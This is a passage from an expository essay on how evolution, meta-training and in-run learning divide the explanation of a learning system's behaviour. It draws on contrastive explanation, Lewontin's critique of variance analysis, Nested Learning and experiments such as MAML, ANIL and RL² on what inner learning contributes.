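| Evolution | 1,000 generations | how to learn a task | inborn weights W and plasticity coefficients Π |
| Lifetime | 400 trials of one task | how the task works | plastic weights P |
| Trial | 50 time steps | the signals just shown | the activity of the neurons |

The network has 70 neurons, all connected to each other. With x for their activations and r for their outputs, it runs on these equations:

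τ dx/dt = (W + Π ⊙ P) r − x

r = f(x)

Here f is a nonlinear function, τ is a time constant of 100 milliseconds, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. Each connection therefore has an inborn strength from W plus a learned strength from P, and Π sets how much the learned part counts. W and Π stay fixed during a lifetime. P starts at zero and changes through trial and error:

τ_H dH/dt = Δx rᵀ − H

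P ← P + ηRH

At random moments, the program nudges a neuron's activation by a small amount Δx. Each connection has a trace H that records for about a second which nudges coincided with which inputs. After the answer, each connection changes in proportion to its trace and to the reward R, which is the negative of the error. The learning rate η is 0.03.

Suppose an upward nudge leaves a trace of 0.1 on some connection, and the error on that trial is 0.2. The learned strength changes by 0.03 × (−0.2) × 0.1, or −0.0006. On another trial, a downward nudge leaves a trace of −0.1 and the error is 0.8, so the change is +0.0024. Over the two trials the connection gets stronger by 0.0018, in the direction of the nudge with the smaller error. If the error had been the same both times, the changes would have canceled.

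Evolution strategies, the method that trained VeLO's φ, adjust W and Π. Each generation consists of 500 randomly altered copies of the current network, and each copy spends a lifetime on one randomly chosen task. A copy's score is its average error over the last 100 trials of its lifetime, so early errors don't count against it if it learns in time.

Before evolution, with random inborn weights and every plasticity coefficient at 0.5, the networks performed poorly and improved little over 400 trials. After 1,000 generations, they learned the withheld task from its signals and rewards, and their accuracy rose well above the 50% expected from guessing. The result comes from six runs with different random seeds. Miconi also withheld three other tasks in separate experiments, and all three were much easier for the networks.

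Miconi's experiment strongly supports the view that learning during the run explains behavior. Evolution never selected networks for telling whether two signals were the same. The 14 tasks it did use can each be solved by comparing a weighted sum of the two signals with a threshold. Only two of the 16 tasks, "same" and its opposite, need more. What the network learned about the "same" task must therefore have come from its 400 trials. Miconi also reports that networks evolved without plasticity failed.

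But the network could learn from the trials only because evolution had prepared it. Networks at generation 0 had the same plasticity rule, rewards and number of neurons, and they learned little. To check whether they needed more time, Miconi replaced evolution with one long lifetime of 1,000 successive tasks, without resetting P between them. Performance on the withheld task stayed at chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because that lifetime contained 400,000 trials, while the evolving population had 200 million. It does show that, without evolution, the plasticity rule does not produce a good learner after as many tasks as there were generations.

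Measurements inside the network also indicate how much was inborn. In a typical run, the strongest inborn weights reached about 1.7 in either direction. The learned values in P stayed between −0.11 and 0.11, and the largest plasticity coefficient was 1.83, so learning over a lifetime could not change any connection by more than about 0.2. Small changes to many connections evidently still altered what the network did. Miconi found no obvious pattern in the evolved weights or coefficients that would explain how they make learning possible.

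He also tested whether a simple classifier could read the right answer to the withheld task from the activity of the neurons. The classifier, fitted to half of 250 networks and tested on the other half, could not do so reliably at generation 0. After evolution it could, and learning during the lifetime made the signal steadier around the time of the response. Evolution had apparently made the relevant information available without selecting for its use on this task, and lifetime learning then helped the networks turn it into answers.

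Miconi concludes that "one level's innateness is another level's learning". How much each level learns can also change over time. In the Baldwin effect, selection favors individuals born closer to a useful behavior that their ancestors had to learn, and the behavior gradually becomes inborn. Miconi's networks had to learn their task in each lifetime because it was chosen at random. If the task had always been the same, evolution could have built the answer into W, leaving little to learn.

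## The view that no level has priority

Miconi's networks needed both evolution and a lifetime of trials to learn the withheld task, so it is hard to say which contributed more. Some people conclude that it is a mistake to look for one level that explains behavior better than the rest.

There are two different reasons for thinking that no level has priority. The first is that every explanation answers a particular question, and different questions call for different levels. The second is that all levels are the same kind of process running at different speeds, so there is no basis for ranking them.

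### The question selects the level

In 1981 the philosopher Alan Garfinkel discussed the bank robber Willie Sutton, who told a priest that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. The priest had wanted to know why Sutton robbed instead of living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of other places.

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, built a theory on this kind of ambiguity. An explanation is an answer to a why-question, and a why-question has three parts:

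Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the fact to be explained. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes P. R is the relevance relation, which specifies the kind of reason the questioner wants. If we ask why Adam ate the apple rather than a pear, the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. If we ask why he ate it rather than refusing it, the answer has to mention his motives. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* calls the alternatives that did not happen foils. On this account, explaining a fact roughly means showing why it happened rather than any of its foils.

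The overshoot in the worked example has several foils, and each one leads to a different answer.

| Why does the optimizer overshoot by 27% on the steep task... | What differs | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| when it does not overshoot on the gentle task? | the task | h is 4, above the limit of 3.15 |
| when an optimizer trained only on the steep task does not? | φ, and the tasks behind it | the gentle task raised φ from 0.25 to 0.318 |
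| and not by 5%, like an optimizer judged after one step? | φ, and the unroll length | meta-training judged it after two steps |
| and not by 9%, like an optimizer scored on the loss after each step? | φ, and the score | meta-training counted only the final loss |

Meta-training cannot be the answer to the question in the first row, because the same φ is used for both tasks. The steepness of the task cannot be the answer to the other three questions, because their optimizers are all run on the same task.

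In the last three rows, both φ and the history behind it differ, so a mechanism explanation and an origin explanation are both available. Choosing between them depends on R as well as the contrast. Van Fraassen points out that one can say blood circulates because the heart pumps it, or because it has to bring oxygen to the tissues. The right answer depends on whether the questioner wants a cause or a function.

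This theory also limits what screening off can prove. Van Fraassen accepts that if one answer screens off another, and not the reverse, it is better in some respect. But this matters only when both answer the question being asked. Suppose we know that Paul murdered Peter and want to know what physically killed Peter. "A heavy blow on the head" is a good answer, even if some fact of another kind screens it off. Similarly, if someone asks what in meta-training led to the overshoot, the number 0.318 cannot displace an answer because it doesn't answer that question. Van Fraassen adds that in a deterministic process, many earlier states may explain the present one equally well, even though each is screened off by another.

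Van Fraassen judges an answer partly by how much it favors the fact over its foils, so not every true answer is a good one. For example, the optimizer with two step sizes jumps to −3 on the steep task. It is true that it does so because meta-training minimized the loss on both tasks, but this answer does not favor the jump over going straight to zero. The answer that its first step size was already the larger one when meta-training began does favor the jump.

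Dennis Temple objected in *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (1988) that the contrast adds nothing new, because "Why P rather than Q?" can be read as a question about the ordinary statement "P and not Q". But answering the two questions seems to require different amounts of explanation. To explain the statement that the optimizer overshoots on the steep task and not on the gentle one, we would have to account for both runs, including why φ is 0.318, whereas citing h is enough to explain the contrast.

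A more practical difficulty is that a contrast picks out a level only if the cases differ at that level alone. The two versions of Celo differed only in the order of their meta-training, so that order explains the gap between their scores. VeLO and Celo2 differ in design, meta-training tasks and computation, so merely asking why one succeeds where the other fails does not identify which difference matters.

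Two explanations can concern the same level and both be true, so we have to check whether they are compatible before treating them as rivals. MacDougall-Shackleton describes a gene that becomes more active in part of a songbird's brain when the bird hears songs of its own species. One hypothesis is that this part of the brain stores memories of songs. Another is that the activity reflects attention. Both hypotheses concern present mechanisms, and both could be true.

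### Triggers and structures

Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes also seems to give each level its own explanatory role. In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, Dretske (2004) defines a triggering cause as an event or condition that the effect regularly follows. A structuring cause is whatever makes the trigger have that effect. In his example, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. He uses the distinction to argue that facts about what a mental state represents can be structuring causes of behavior, even though biological events trigger it.

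On the steep task, the first gradient is 4, and it triggers an update of −1.271. Meta-training is a structuring cause because it is why a gradient of 4 leads to this update rather than the update of −1 that would occur with φ at 0.25. The two causes do not compete, since the gradient explains why an update happened at that moment and meta-training explains why it had that size.

A fast level can supply structuring causes as well as triggers. One example is the optimizer with a memory of past gradients, which passed the minimum of the gentle task on its seventh step. Each of the first six gradients triggered its own update. Together they also filled the memory, which made the seventh gradient produce a larger step than it otherwise would have. The earlier gradients were therefore structuring causes of the seventh step, although they belonged to the same run.

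The same is true of examples in a language model's input. Each example triggers activity in the network, and that activity changes how the network responds to the next case. Dretske's distinction is therefore relative to a particular effect, because one process can trigger one effect and be a structuring cause of another.

### A cause of the right size

Even when we know which level to cite, we still have to decide how precisely to describe the cause. In 1992, the philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's scarlet color was enough to make it peck, but so was the fact that it was red, and citing "scarlet" wrongly suggests that the pigeon would not have pecked at a crimson one. Yablo said that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with no unnecessary detail and nothing important missing. James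 Woodward later developed a version of this idea in which we should describe a cause so that changes in it correspond to changes in the effect.

"It overshoots because φ is 0.318" is too specific, as "scarlet" was, because any φ above 0.25 would cause overshoot on the steep task. If the question also covers other tasks, the proportional cause is that φh is greater than 1. This fact belongs to neither level because it is about the optimizer and the task together. Explaining why the overshoot is 27% requires the exact value, φh = 1.27.

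An origin can be proportional too. Any optimizer meta-trained on the steep task and one other task, with a single step size and the usual score, overshoots on the steep task exactly when the other task is gentler. Among these optimizers, "the other task was gentler" matches the overshoot as well as "φ is above 0.25" does.

Outside the group, the match with the origin fails, as the program with a typed-in 0.318 showed. The match with φ still holds, so the mechanism explanation covers more cases. This advantage counts against the claim that the levels are always equal. But it does not help someone designing meta-training who needs to know which tasks lead to which φ.

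### Percentages of responsibility

Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, argues that when several levels contribute to a result, it is usually impossible to measure how much each one contributed. The article first appeared in 1974, during a dispute over how much of the difference in people's IQ scores was due to their genes.

The geneticist Lewontin compares two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But when one man only prepares mortar for the other to build with, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick is a senseless way to divide the credit. Genes and environments combine like mortar and bricks, and so do a learning rule and the run in which it operates.

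Statisticians avoid this problem by asking about differences. They ask how much of the variation in height goes with variation in genes, and how much with variation in environment. This is the analysis of variance. To see what is wrong with using it to rank causes, suppose that one learned optimizer had its meta-training on short runs and another on long runs. Someone tests both on runs of two lengths and records these final losses:

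| Meta-training | After 100 steps | After 10,000 steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short runs | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Long runs | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The analysis splits each result into the overall average, an effect of the optimizer, an effect of the run length, and an interaction, which is whatever remains. For the lowest loss in the table, the split is

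0.10 = 0.40 − 0.05 − 0.15 − 0.10

In every cell, the optimizer has an effect of 0.05 in one direction or the other, run length 0.15, and their interaction 0.10. The variance, which is the average squared difference from the mean of 0.40, is 0.035. Squaring each effect gives its share of the variance, which is 0.0025 (about 7%) for the optimizer, 0.0225 (about 64%) for run length, and 0.01 (about 29%) for the interaction.

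How much the choice of optimizer seems to matter depends on which runs we include. If we look only at runs of 10,000 steps, the losses are 0.40 and 0.10, and the optimizer accounts for all of the difference. If nine runs in ten are long, the optimizer's share rises from 7% to 59% and the share for run length falls to 28%, even though the optimizers and every loss in the table are the same as before.

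Lewontin calls such an analysis local because its results depend on which genes and environments the population contains. A simple change of environment can completely alter even a trait with a heritability of 100%, meaning that genetic differences account for all the variation in it.

He also warns that removing one source of variance need not reduce the total. In the table, if everyone switches to the optimizer with long meta-training runs, no variation between optimizers remains, but the losses become 0.60 and 0.10, and the total variance rises from 0.035 to 0.0625. Differences between optimizers had accounted for only 7% of the original variance.

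According to Lewontin, the analysis measures how each factor works only if the effects add up, so that switching optimizers changes the loss by the same amount on every run. Even then, the percentages depend on the mix of runs, though the size of each effect does not. The worked example is far from this case because φ and h multiply each other.

Lewontin recommends studying the norm of reaction instead of percentages. The norm of reaction lists the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. In his fruit fly example, temperature affected larval survival differently for many of the genetic types in a natural population, so the type that survived best at one temperature could do worse than others at another. The four losses in the middle of the table are a small norm of reaction. They show that the optimizer meta-trained on short runs is better for 100 steps and worse for 10,000,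 which the percentages don't show.

The philosopher Northcott agrees that the analysis of variance is a poor measure of causal strength and proposes a different one. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's own examples do not clearly separate effects from measurable factors. Taylor thinks they obscure how hard it is to trace an observed difference between plant varieties to the particular genes and conditions that produce it. The table above has the same gap, because "meta-training on long runs" is a label for a whole optimizer, and the losses do not show which features of its φ help it on long runs.

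Lewontin's argument rules out a ranking of levels that holds for every comparison, but one level can still matter more than another in a particular comparison. If someone has decided to train for 10,000 steps and is choosing between these two optimizers, the choice of optimizer accounts for the entire difference in the result.

### Levels as rates of change

The other argument that no level has priority starts from the learning processes. In Behrouz and colleagues' Nested Learning framework, every part of a learning system is a memory that changes in response to its own stream of data. The parts differ in what data they receive and how often they change.

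A component's frequency is the number of times it updates per unit of time, where one unit is one update over one data point. Component A is faster than component B if A's frequency is higher. If their frequencies are equal, A still counts as faster when computing B's state at some moment requires A's state at that moment. Components with equal frequencies and no such dependence share a level. The levels are ordered by speed, with the slowest at the top.

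Momentum shows how this works. In simplified form, an optimizer with momentum keeps a running total m of past gradients and subtracts it from the weights W:

m ← m + ηg

W ← W − m

Behrouz and colleagues point out that the first line is itself a step of gradient descent. The new m is the value that minimizes

−⟨m, g⟩ + (1/2η)‖m − m_old‖²

The first term is low when m points in the direction of the latest gradient g, and the second keeps m close to its old value. So m learns to store gradients while W learns the task from m. Training with momentum therefore has two levels, where plain gradient descent has one. In practice m also decays over time, which corresponds to an extra penalty on its size.

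This memory is short. With a decay of 0.9 per step, the latest seven gradients carry just over half the total weight, and everything before the latest 44 carries less than 1%. If a network learns one task after another, its momentum soon contains almost nothing about the early tasks, and the optimizer may move the weights in directions that undo what the network learned from them. Behrouz and colleagues designed M3, an optimizer with a second, slower momentum, to address this. M3 reached a lower loss than AdamW and Muon on an image classification task, but it ran more slowly than Muon on language models.

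Behrouz and colleagues extend the same description to language models. They treat pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, as a kind of in-context learning whose context is the entire training set. This uses the term far more broadly than usual, since pre-training changes the model's weights. Brown and colleagues had found that ordinary in-context learning improved with model size. Behrouz and colleagues instead see it as a direct consequence of having more than one level, although they admit that it works well only if the slow level has been trained well.

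Transformers then have levels at two extremes of frequency. Their attention component, which relates each word to the earlier ones, responds anew to every input, and Behrouz and colleagues assign it an infinite frequency. The blocks that hold most of the stored knowledge have a frequency of zero once training ends. Behrouz and colleagues compare such a model to a person with amnesia who remembers the distant past and the present moment but cannot form new long-term memories.

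Learned optimizers also fit the scheme. Like a hand-written optimizer with momentum, a learned optimizer compresses gradients into a memory, but it has additional parameters that people train at the slowest level.

### Hope

Behrouz and colleagues built a model called Hope to test these ideas. It fills the gap between the two extremes with a chain of blocks that update at different frequencies. A fast block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it stored. A slower block may still hold that information, and the network can recover it from there.

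Hope also has a part that changes how it learns while it reads. An attention component or a similar memory turns each word into a key, which works like an address, and a value, the content to store there. In most models fixed weights produce the keys and values, but in Hope they come from memories that update as the model reads. Other memories set the learning rate and how much old content to retain. Each memory also generates the target it learns from. Meta-training sets only the memories' starting states, though one can also describe such a network as a fixed rule with a larger memory.

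The results were good, with one clear weakness.

| Test | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 17.92 | 15.60 | 14.39 |
| Average accuracy on language and common-sense tests | 53.4% | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| Finding a long identifier in 16,000 tokens of text | 40.8% | 21.2% | 24.8% |
| Score on FDA, a test of recalling facts from a text | 67.3 | 37.6 | 41.9 |

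Titans is an earlier memory design from the same line of work. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. The first two rows come from models with 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Hope predicts text better than the other two models, but the transformer is better at retrieving exact details because it keeps the whole text available, while Hope has to compress it.

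The extra levels helped most when a model had to learn things in sequence. Behrouz and colleagues had models learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their input. An ordinary model that learned one language after the other lost most of what it had learned. A version of Hope with three additional memory levels scored nearly as well as the ordinary model had when it learned each language separately. Behrouz and colleagues do not consider forgetting solved, because any memory of limited size has to discard something.

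They also moved single components between levels. When they moved the component that produces values from a fast level to the slowest one, perplexity rose from 12.24 to 13.90 and accuracy fell from 58.1% to 55.1%. Doing the same with the component that produces queries, which look things up in the memory, left perplexity about the same and lowered accuracy slightly. The speed at which a component changes can therefore matter a great deal, depending on the component.

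### A loop that can run away

A system in which every part helps to set every other part's learning can become unstable. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, adapted Hope's self-modifying part to images and found that the original update did not train stably. Their network has five memories, for content, keys, values, learning rate and retention. All five follow one equation, which for a memory M consisting of a single number is

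M ← M(α − ηk² − η(k − v)k)

Here k is the key, v the value, η the learning rate and α the fraction of the old memory to retain. If the factor in parentheses has an absolute value greater than 1, M grows. With k = 1, v = 0, α = 0.9 and η = 1, the factor is −1.1, so M grows by 10% and changes sign. The worked example diverges similarly when φh is greater than 2. There φ stays fixed during a run, but these memories produce the next k, v, η and α, so growth in one step can cause more growth in the next.

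Peng and colleagues solved this by limiting the learning rate in two ways. One limit keeps the magnitude of α − ηk² no larger than α. The other keeps the last term below 1 − α. The two parts then add up to at most 1, so the memory cannot grow. In the example, the second limit reduces η to about 0.1, and the factor becomes 0.7. The drawback is that a memory that retains more has to learn in smaller steps. With these limits, the network achieved competitive results on standard tests of image classification, object detection and segmentation.

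The instability supports the view that no level has priority, because the factor depends on quantities from four memories, and none of these quantities is too large or too small by itself. The solution supports that view less. People wrote the limits, and no memory in the loop can change them, so the limits explain why the finished network stays stable better than anything the memories have learned.

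### Causes that run both ways

Biologists have described similar loops. In *Cause and effect in biology revisited* (2011), Kevin Laland and colleagues argued that Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes encourages people to think that causation runs only one way, with natural selection shaping organisms, and their development and behavior merely carrying out the result. They argued that organisms also change the selection that acts on them, and called this reciprocal causation. In a standard example, people who kept cattle created conditions that favored genes for digesting milk in adulthood, and the spread of those genes made dairy farming more useful.

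Meta-training has a loop of this kind. In the worked example, φ = 0.1 determines how the two runs go, and the losses of those runs move φ to 0.184, which determines how the next two go. The loop ends when meta-training ends, because later runs cannot change φ. Biological evolution has no such cutoff, so reciprocal causation is a more serious problem for Mayr's distinction than for the distinction between meta-training and use.

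Even while a loop lasts, we can separate its steps. One value of φ leads to a pair of runs, which lead to the next value. The losses of one such pair explain why φ moved from 0.1 to 0.184, and the new φ explains why the next runs ended closer to the minimum. Reciprocal causation therefore shows that neither process is the ultimate source of the other, but questions about them can still have different answers.

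### Does a common description mean a common explanation?

Nested Learning describes all levels in the same terms. Even if its description is right for every level, it doesn't follow that the levels explain the same things. In the worked example, gradient descent changes θ during a run, with step size φ, and changes φ during meta-training. Halving the meta-training step size would make φ approach 0.318 more slowly, but the finished optimizer would still overshoot. Halving φ itself would remove the overshoot. The two step sizes play the same role in the same kind of equation, but only φ affects the finished optimizer's behavior.

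Behrouz and colleagues could reply that they never claimed otherwise. They hold that a model's outputs depend on the whole system of levels and not on any one component. Their evidence is that the same architecture can learn very different solutions with different optimizers. That is a good reason to study the levels together, but the levels can still explain different features of the outputs, just as Lewontin's bricklayer and mortar mixer are both necessary for the wall and explain different features of it.

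The worked example counts against the stronger claim that a level's frequency determines its role in an explanation. Meta-training takes four inner steps for every change to φ, two on each task. Suppose it runs each task twice before each change. φ now changes half as often relative to θ, but the repeated runs give the same slope, so φ still ends at 0.318 and the overshoot is still 27%. Now suppose that meta-training still runs each task twice but judges each run after one step. The frequency returns to the original four inner steps per change, but the overshoot is 5%.

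Frequency has more influence in Hope, where the slower blocks are still changing while the model is in use. Behrouz and colleagues found that versions whose slowest block updated more often did worse on long texts. They attribute this to the block adapting faster but keeping what it has learned for less time. Frequency matters here because it affects what information is still in the block when the model has to use it.

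## Does the inner learning do the work?

Researchers can test these views by stopping a system from learning during the run. Its performance should collapse if that learning explains what it does, and should change little if meta-training has already produced most of its ability. Tests since 2016 have supported both views, and the choice of tasks accounts for much of the disagreement.

### A starting point for fast learning

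Much of the argument concerns MAML, or model-agnostic meta-learning, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. MAML keeps ordinary gradient descent as the learning rule and meta-trains the weights θ that the network starts from. For each task i, the inner loop takes one or a few steps from that start:

θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

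The outer loop then moves the start so that the losses after those steps go down:

θ ← θ − β∇ Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

The second gradient is with respect to the starting weights, so computing it requires differentiating through the inner step. The second loss uses fresh examples from the same task, so memorizing the first ones doesn't help.

Finn and colleagues offered two explanations for why this works. The starting weights may already produce features that suit many tasks, so that small changes, mainly to the last layer, are enough. Or the starting weights may be ones that can be changed slightly to reduce the loss a great deal. The inner loop contributes little under the first explanation but is essential under the second.

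Both can happen in the worked example if meta-training chooses the starting weight instead of the step size, which stays at 0.318 with two inner steps. The gentle and steep tasks both have their minimum at zero, so the best starting weight is zero, and the inner loop leaves it unchanged. If the gentle task's minimum is moved to 1 and the steep task's to −1, meta-training sets the starting weight to 0.82. This is near the gentle task's minimum because two steps cover only 53% of the distance on that task, compared with 93% on the steep one. Ordinary training on both tasks at once, with no inner loop, would settle at −0.6.

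| Source of the start | Start | Sum of losses before inner training | Sum of losses after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-training with an inner loop | 0.82 | 6.64 | 0.039 |
| Joint training without one | −0.6 | 1.60 | 0.279 |

The meta-trained start performs much worse than the other before the inner loop runs and much better afterward. So MAML can produce a system whose inner loop adds nothing or a system that is useless without its inner loop, depending on how much the tasks' solutions have in common.

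### Taking the inner loop away

Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, asked which of these describes MAML on image classification. In their main test, a network sees one or five labeled photos from each of five unfamiliar classes, then classifies new photos. Guessing would score 20%. The network has four convolutional layers, which they call the body, and a final layer, the head. Classes are assigned to outputs arbitrarily, and the assignment changes from task to task, so the head has to adapt. They wanted to find out whether the body also adapts.

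"Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?" removes MAML's inner loop in stages. It first trains a network with ordinary MAML and freezes the body at test time. Next, it removes the body's inner updates from training as well, a method called ANIL, for "almost no inner loop". Finally, in NIL ("no inner loop"), it trains with ANIL, discards the head at test time, and classifies a photo by comparing its features with those of the labeled photos.

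| What inner training changes | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network (MAML) | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| Head only at test time, after MAML training | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| Head only, in training and at test time (ANIL) | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| Nothing at test time (NIL) | 48.0% | 62.2% |

Inner learning in the body therefore added at most about two percentage points. Raghu and colleagues also compared each layer's activity before and after adaptation, on a scale where 1 means identical. The body's layers scored above 0.9 and the head scored below 0.5. This pattern was already present a third of the way through training. On these tasks, the evidence favors the outermost process and the finished mechanism as explanations of the system's behavior over learning during the run.

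NIL's performance does not show that the run contributed nothing, because NIL still has the labeled photos and could only guess which class is which without them. It just doesn't change any weights. *From Trajectories to Instructions* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, goes further by describing a variant of MAML that drops the inner loop and adjusts the network according to a description of the task in words. The network still needs information about the current task, but that information need not come through gradient steps.

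The inner loop mattered more during training than in use. Raghu and colleagues trained the body in several ways and tested each version with NIL's comparison rule, using one example per class. Features from MAML training scored 48.4%, and those from ordinary classification of all the training classes scored 39.7%. Training on all the tasks together, with no inner loop and no task-specific head, gave 26.5%, below the 32.9% from random, untrained features. So an origin explanation of the finished network has to include inner learning that the network hardly needs in use.

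Later work limits the result to tasks that resemble the training tasks. *Meta-ticket* (2022) discusses BOIL, which reverses ANIL by adapting the body instead of the head. BOIL beat both MAML and ANIL when the test images came from a different dataset. The choice between 0.82 and −0.6 has a real counterpart in *Robust Neural Stimulation Response Modeling Through Meta-Learning and Pretraining* (2026), which compares two models of how neurons respond to stimulation. They had the same architecture and training data, but only one simulated an inner loop during training, and it was more accurate however much data the models had for adapting to a new session.

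Some tasks cannot be solved without inner-loop learning. In *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026) trained networks to produce sequences that alternate between two numbers, such as "5 42 5 42". The network gets no input that identifies the pair, so its weights must encode it. Scores from 0 to 1 measured how closely the network's sequences matched the correct ones. A transformer initialized with MAML scored 1.00 after a single update on 100 example sequences, while randomly initialized transformers averaged 0.062 after five updates. If the inner loop were frozen, the same network would have to serve every pair of numbers, with nothing to indicate which pair to produce.

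Tenenbaum and McCoy also took the adapted weights for the pair (1, 5), added those for (2, 6) and subtracted those for (2, 5). The resulting network produced (1, 6), though nobody had trained it on that pair. The average score over 100 such combinations was again 1.00. It seems that one part of each update sets the first number and another part sets the second. This additive structure was much less robust in randomly initialized and pre-trained networks. Meta-training had therefore shaped what an inner step would do, while the step itself supplied the numbers.

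However, the tasks and the score did not determine which arrangement a given network would reach, as was also true of the optimizer with two step sizes. In a harder family of tasks, where the sequences also varied in length, ten recurrent networks went through the same meta-training from different random starts. Three ended up with weights that combined well when the researchers described the tasks in one way, and five with weights that combined well under another description. The other two did not combine well under any description the researchers tried.

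### Learning with frozen weights

The opposite experiment stops every weight from changing and leaves only the network's internal activity free to change. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) did this with recurrent networks. At each step the network receives its current observation, its last action and the reward that followed. A slow reinforcement learning algorithm trains the weights over many tasks. The network's activity carries over from step to step within a task and resets when the next one begins. After training, the researchers froze the weights and gave the network new tasks, so any learning that remained was in-context learning.

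A simple test is the bandit problem, in which each of several slot machine arms pays out with its own unknown probability. The player must try different arms but spend most pulls on a good one. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the frozen network of Duan and colleagues collected 83.5 rewards on average. Random choice collected 49.9, and the Gittins index, a classical method with an optimality guarantee for a closely related problem, collected 82.8. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network collected 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins index, and it performed as well as the index. The network could therefore carry out the better strategy, and the shortfall came from the outer algorithm's failure to find it.

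In the most important control, Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs, and the network did no better than chance. The weights alone therefore did not solve these problems, and the network also needed the reward information it received during the run. This result is the clearest support for the view that learning during the run explains behavior. It agrees with Miconi's experiment, in which evolved networks learned a task that had not been used during their evolution.

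Meta-training still shaped how the networks learned. Wang and colleagues trained some of them on pairs of arms whose payout probabilities added up to 1, so a payout on one arm was also evidence about the other. These networks did better on such pairs than networks trained on independent arms, but worse when the arms were independent.

Another of their tasks had eleven arms and only five pulls. One arm gave a reward of 5, nine gave 1, and the last gave at most 1, but its exact amount revealed which arm gave 5. Pulling that last arm first gives up a little immediate reward but allows four pulls worth 5 each, for a total of about 20.6. Searching the other ten arms at random, and staying with the best one once found, yields 11 on average. The network learned to give up the immediate reward for the information. Two standard bandit algorithms did not, because they could not use the connection between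 the arms.

The learned procedure also differed from the algorithm that trained the network. In a follow-up, *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) gave a frozen network bandits whose payout probabilities were sometimes stable and sometimes volatile. The network gave recent outcomes more weight in volatile periods, as people do. They point out that its learning rates were orders of magnitude above the outer algorithm's 0.00005. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the outer one scales changes to weights and the inner one scales changes to an estimate of what an arm pays. The adjustment to volatility is better evidence, because nothing in the outer algorithm specified it.

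The same kind of network also learned the monkeys' task with pairs of unfamiliar objects, shown as images on a simulated screen. After training, it needed only one trial with a new pair to choose correctly from then on. But only 14 of the 50 training runs in the 2018 study reached this level, so the same outer process did not reliably produce the inner learner.

### The two-step task

Neuroscientists use a small game, the two-step task, to distinguish two ways of learning from reward. In the 2016 version by Wang and colleagues, a player chooses between two actions, pictured here as buttons. Button 1 leads to room X 75% of the time and to room Y otherwise. Button 2 has the reverse odds. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the better room changes between episodes.

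A model-free learner strengthens whatever action came before a reward, while a model-based learner uses knowledge of how the buttons lead to the rooms. They differ after a rare transition. Suppose that on the first trial a player presses button 2, lands in room X, which button 2 rarely leads to, and gets a reward. X is now 90% likely to be the good room, and button 1 is the better way to reach it. The chance of a reward on the next trial is 0.66 with button 1 and 0.34 with button 2. A model-based learner therefore switches to button 1, even though pressing button 2 was just rewarded.

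| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | repeats | repeats |
| Rare transition, reward | repeats | switches |
| Common transition, no reward | switches | switches |
| Rare transition, no reward | switches | repeats |

With its weights frozen, the network showed the model-based pattern, although a model-free algorithm had trained it. Wang and colleagues caution that the pattern is open to other interpretations. For example, the network might follow a fixed rule such as "after a reward in room X, press button 1". Because the transitions were the same in every episode, meta-training could have built that rule into the weights, and the network would not have to plan.

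The 2018 study looked further back than the last trial and ruled out one model-free alternative. It also examined the network's reward prediction errors, the differences between expected and actual reward. In the one network analyzed, a model-based algorithm accounted for 89% of the variation in these errors and a model-free algorithm for almost none. That makes a crude habit unlikely, but a network can have accurate expectations about the rooms and still store its knowledge of the buttons in its weights.

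On either reading, each level explains part of the behavior. The system can learn which room gives reward in this episode only during the run, but it could have learned which button leads to which room during meta-training.

The question is harder to answer for large language models. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) presented the two-step task as a story about 20 rounds of trading with aliens on two planets, and found that GPT-3's choices looked model-based. *CogBench* (2024) then used the task as a standard measure of model-based choice in language models. But psychologists have published a great deal about the task, and a model trained on that literature might apply a strategy described there. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) notes more generally that it is often hard to tell how far a model's training data overlaps with the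 test.

Researchers also dispute what behavior alone can establish. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. It argues that to perform the two-step task, an agent's architecture needs three things: incremental learning from feedback, a way to evaluate actions by where they lead, and a memory that lasts from the first choice to the outcome. This looks too strict if it means three separate parts, because the frozen recurrent network had only one set of units, and meta-training gave it whatever it needed.

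### The number of training tasks

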